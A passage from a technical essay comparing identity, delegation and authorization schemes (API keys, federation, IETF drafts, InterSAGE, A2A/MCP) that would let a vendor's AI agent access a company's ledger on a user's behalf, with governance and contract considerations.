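2. It sends the statement to the company's login provider and asks for access to the ledger.
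3. The provider returns a grant addressed to the ledger's authorization server.
4. That server decides whether to accept the grant and what access token to issue.

The company's provider signs this grant, so a compromised vendor can't forge one for a user who never logged in. The company can also refuse new grants centrally, and Alice doesn't have to approve each connection.

The method suits C's read less well than this suggests. Alice gives her task to P and may never sign in to the vendor's platform, and P shouldn't forward its own login statement, because such statements are meant only for the application they name. A nightly job may have no logged-in user. The grant must also name a client of the ledger's authorization server. That client would probably be the vendor's whole application, so the ledger would need more information to identify C.

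It works better for M's call to the vendor, because many outside services already accept their customers' login providers and the company's own application has Alice's login statement. The IETF's OAuth group develops the grant format, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on November 22 unless the group updated it.

### Host-issued identity with a delegation from the company

The vendor knows which program is C, and the company knows that M asked for help and what M may read. Each can sign only what it knows:

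1. The vendor issues C a credential that contains C's public key.
2. C sends this credential to M.
3. M presents its own token and C's credential to the company's authorization server.
4. The server checks the vendor's signature and M's permissions. It then issues a token that names Alice, M and C, allows C to read only the rates table and works only with C's key.
5. C uses the token at the ledger.

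A compromised vendor could misuse this token, but it couldn't create a delegation that M never requested. The company can end the delegation, and the vendor can withdraw C's identity. Kasselman and colleagues also let each side subscribe to the other's security notices, so the company could react when the vendor reported a problem with C.

The company's half is ordinary token exchange, with an actor from outside the domain. The vendor's half still needs a common format.

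#### The Workload Authorization Grant draft

Carleton's draft, published in August 2026, proposes such a format. The platform runs a separate issuer for each customer. An administrator at Alice's company adds the issuer for her company to an allowlist once and decides which agent properties grant which permissions. For example, an agent with the role `currency-checker` might have permission to read the rates table.

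When C needs access, it presents a grant signed by the platform. The grant contains a random identifier that the platform never reuses, along with C's name, groups and roles. The company's authorization server must accept identifiers it has never seen, as long as the issuer is on the list. The vendor can therefore start C without registering it with the company, and the company keeps its existing access tokens.

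The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf. It would connect C to Alice's company, because the issuer belongs to that customer, but not to M or Alice. Carleton intends the draft to work with delegation methods that name the agent as the actor, and leaves the details to later documents.

To retire C, the vendor stops signing grants for it. Carleton's sample grant is valid for five minutes. If the resulting access token lasted another ten minutes, C could keep its access for up to 15 minutes after retirement. The draft still leaves open how to tie the grant to a key, so someone who stole a copy of the grant could use it.

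Carleton works at Anthropic but calls the text "an early, exploratory individual draft" that doesn't represent Anthropic's plans. No IETF working group has adopted this version, most of its sections are placeholders, and it expires on February 4, 2027.

### Identifiers without a common issuer

C could also name itself with its public key, as in Prakash's protocol, or with a decentralized identifier (DID), which lets an agent publish its keys without a central issuer. Either way, the ledger could verify that C controls the key, but not who runs C.

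Such names are also easy to create in bulk. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 88 agents per person, so a long list of agents recommending C would be weak evidence that C is honest.

Zou and colleagues use decentralized identifiers (DIDs) in InterSAGE, the identity-card design described earlier. Before two agents from different organizations work together, they check each other's cards and sign fresh random numbers. Trust is still centralized, because both sides verify the cards against one global registry, and the design assumes that nobody has compromised its root key.

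| Arrangement | Who vouches for what | What the ledger can verify | Who can cut C off | What the parties disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The company, for whoever has the key | The key is valid | The company | A reusable secret goes to the vendor |
| Federation | The vendor, for C | C's name | The vendor, or the company by blocking C | The ledger receives the vendor's name for C |
| Identity chaining | The vendor, for C and its link to Alice | The company's token, which relies on the vendor's grant | Either side | The vendor receives Alice's identifier or a pseudonym |
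| Shared login provider | The company, for Alice and the vendor's access | Alice and the vendor's application | The company | The vendor receives Alice's login identity |
| Host identity and company delegation | The vendor for C, the company for the task | C, its key, M and Alice | Either side | The ledger receives the whole chain, and so does the vendor if it can read the token |
| Key or DID | Nobody, unless others sign statements about C | C controls a key | The company, by withdrawing C's permission | Services can link C's requests if it reuses the key |

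For a vendor the company already knows, a host identity with a delegation from the company is the strongest of these options, because the ledger can check the most and neither side has to vouch for something it can't observe. Identity chaining is easier to adopt because its specification is nearly finished.

### Delegation without an earlier agreement

All of these arrangements except the last need some agreement before C's first request. This is manageable for one vendor, but 100 companies that all wanted to use one another's agents would form 4,950 pairs. Reece's draft, which covers this wider case, sets ten requirements and deliberately proposes no solution.

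Above all, a service must be able to verify a chain of delegations from another organization without an agreement made for that interaction. The ledger should need only the token and locally stored data to confirm that every step narrowed the authority and that no agent changed the user's identity. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism does all this while also supporting revocation and a joint audit record. Identity chaining falls short because it needs an existing trust relationship and leaves each server to enforce the narrowing.

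Some initial trust is unavoidable even in Reece's account. Software can fetch a new vendor's public keys automatically, but someone has to confirm that they really belong to that vendor. The vendor can then sign each new key with the previous one, so no one has to repeat the check.

Reece also wants the ledger to decide on each request without calling the other organization, which makes revocation slower. If the ledger updated its list of revoked agents every five minutes, C could keep reading for almost five minutes after losing its authority. The draft therefore requires a maximum age for such lists, so the ledger can refuse requests when its copy is too old.

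#### Approval that survives delegation

If an action needs a person's approval, such as releasing a large payment, that rule must also be passed on with the delegated authority so that no agent along the chain can drop it. If Alice approves a payment, her approval must apply only to that amount and recipient, and only once.

The service should use up the approval only when it allows the action. Otherwise, an attacker could use up Alice's approvals one by one by submitting requests with slightly wrong details, and the log would show the service correctly refusing bad requests.

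The draft includes reports on two outside implementations. Both meet much of this requirement, but neither carries the approval rule along the delegation chain. Reece reports a third implementation that covers all ten requirements but hasn't yet published the details.

Reece's text is an individual draft addressed to the IETF's workload identity group. The current revision, from August 2026, expires on March 4, 2027. Alice's company needs little of the draft while it uses one vendor under contract, but it would need much more if P chose currency checkers from a public directory at run time.

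In both cases, if C still has an old API key for the ledger, a valid delegation doesn't prove that C used the delegation rather than the key for a particular read. The company should revoke the key when it introduces the token.

### What A2A and MCP settle

M might call C through A2A, which lets agents publish cards describing their abilities and hand tasks to one another. Zou and colleagues report that A2A's security guidance focuses on HTTPS and OAuth. The vendor can use these to secure the connection and check M's access. But they also note that A2A doesn't yet standardize agent identities, structured delegation chains or trust between domains. The two companies would have to agree separately on how C shows the ledger that it works for M.

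Zou and colleagues say that MCP's core specification has no agent identity and no way for two agents to authenticate each other. They also say it has no authorization rules beyond securing the connection. That last claim seems too strong, since MCP at least partly met several of Dantuluri and Sundi's requirements. Zou and colleagues propose InterSAGE to fill these gaps, so they have some interest in making the gaps look large.

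An MCP extension, still a proposal in August 2026, would let a tool server accept identities from an agent's platform through workload identity federation. Carleton wants the Workload Authorization Grant to be compatible with the extension. The extension recommends that authorization servers rely only on signing keys that belong to a single customer, while Carleton requires a separate issuer for each customer. Carleton doesn't mention the extension linking a sub-agent to its parent.

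### Governing agents across organizations

Technical standards can show who signed a request, but they don't determine who must investigate a bad one. Reid and colleagues, who work at Gradient Institute, wrote their framework for Australia's industry department and published it on August 10, 2026. They sort systems of agents by the rules that all the agents have in common:

| Level of governance | Shared rules | Example in the invoice task |
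|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization governs every agent | P, R, M and W |
| Federated | Several organizations accept a common agreement | M and C, if the company and the vendor have such an agreement |
| Open | No authority covers all the agents | P picks an unknown currency checker online |

The company has less direct control at each level. It can inspect M's configuration and stop M at any time, but its control over C depends on the agreement. An unknown agent may not be bound by any agreement, and Reid and colleagues recommend treating it as untrustworthy even if it seems cooperative.

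Separate logs are a particular problem for C. Each company keeps its own, so an investigator may be unable to connect M's request, C's work and the ledger read. The framework recommends identities that both companies can check, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and signed records from each company. A signature wouldn't prove that C did what the record describes, but it would commit the vendor to that account.

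The other problem is that a company can't, on its own, undo a deal made on another company's platform or take back data sent there. In the framework's example, a buyer mistakenly authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Similarly, once C has read the rates table, revoking its token doesn't remove the rates from the vendor's systems. The company could reduce the harm by replacing supplier names with codes beforehand, since C doesn't need the names.

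The framework is a selection of risks and controls drawn from research and industry consultations, and it doesn't measure how often these failures happen. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that organizations rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose, so much of the framework's advice for the federated and open levels is for systems that few companies run yet.

### InterSAGE's ban on delegation across tenants

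Reece wants authority to pass safely from one organization to another, but InterSAGE prohibits a parent agent from creating a child in another organization. Each agent belongs to a tenant, a separate area for one customer or organization, and a child always inherits its parent's tenant. Zou and colleagues call delegation to another tenant "structurally impossible".

This prevents M from creating a child in the vendor's tenant and passing on its authority there. It also keeps each branch of agents under one organization, so revoking a parent can stop all its descendants without another company's cooperation.

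M could still work with C as an equal once each had checked the other's identity card. Their session would include only the permissions that both cards allow. If M's card allowed only reading the ledger and C's allowed only looking up exchange rates, C could do nothing for M until the company also gave M permission to look up exchange rates. Because C would not be M's child, revoking M would not revoke C, and the company would have to end the session separately.

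A tenant need not correspond to a physical location. Under Carleton's design, the vendor runs C on its own machines but under an issuer reserved for Alice's company. InterSAGE might then treat C as part of the company's tenant, although a child must also inherit its parent's deployment environment. The ban makes sense for an agent that serves many customers, but it is too strict for one that the vendor runs only for Alice's company.

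### Children that the host starts unseen

C may start sub-agents of its own. For example, it might send one to each of five banks' websites for exchange rates and return only the final answer to M. Neither M nor the company's issuer would have taken part in creating those sub-agents.

If the sub-agents use C's credential, the ledger records their actions as C's. Tying a token to C's key or limiting delegation depth doesn't solve this, because the host can let any sub-agent sign with that key.

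If the host gives each child its own identity, the ledger can at least log a different name. Under Carleton's draft, however, the company's authorization server must accept new identifiers from the vendor's issuer, and their access depends on the properties the vendor assigns. A child with the role `currency-checker` would get the same access to the rates table as C, but the grant wouldn't identify C as its parent, so the company would see a new agent without knowing why it existed.

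Hardware evidence could help by confirming which program the vendor runs. Kasselman and colleagues allow issuers to consider it before issuing a credential, while Carleton doesn't include it. But C can copy a table into a message, and a child on another machine can then read the table without contacting the ledger. Evidence about C's machine wouldn't reveal that child.

The company can still limit what hidden children could do. If C's token allows only one read of one table, its children can share only that access, however many there are. Better still, M could read the agreed rate itself and send it to C with the amount, currency and date, so that C needs no access to the ledger.

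### Whether a contract can replace proof

A contract can cover what the company can't observe. It could require the vendor to:

- give every child its own identity and report its parent;
- keep company data away from other vendors' agents;
- stop C's children when C stops;
- keep signed records and open them to an auditor.

For a simple currency lookup, this is probably enough. The company already trusts the vendor to return the right exchange rate, and an amount without a supplier's name reveals little. Demanding proof about every sub-agent would take more effort than the information is worth.

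A contract can't replace the ledger's own checks. It doesn't stop a stolen token from working, and the vendor may break the contract without knowing, for example if an attacker controls C. Reid and colleagues point out that disputes move at human or legal speed, while agents can complete many actions before anyone notices. The signed records would help the company show afterwards that the vendor broke its promise, but only for activity the vendor recorded.

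The right balance therefore depends on whether compensation can repair the damage. If C's children leak an agreed exchange rate, compensation may be enough. But if they could release payments, the money might be gone before the company opened a dispute, so the company shouldn't let any agent on the vendor's platform release payments.
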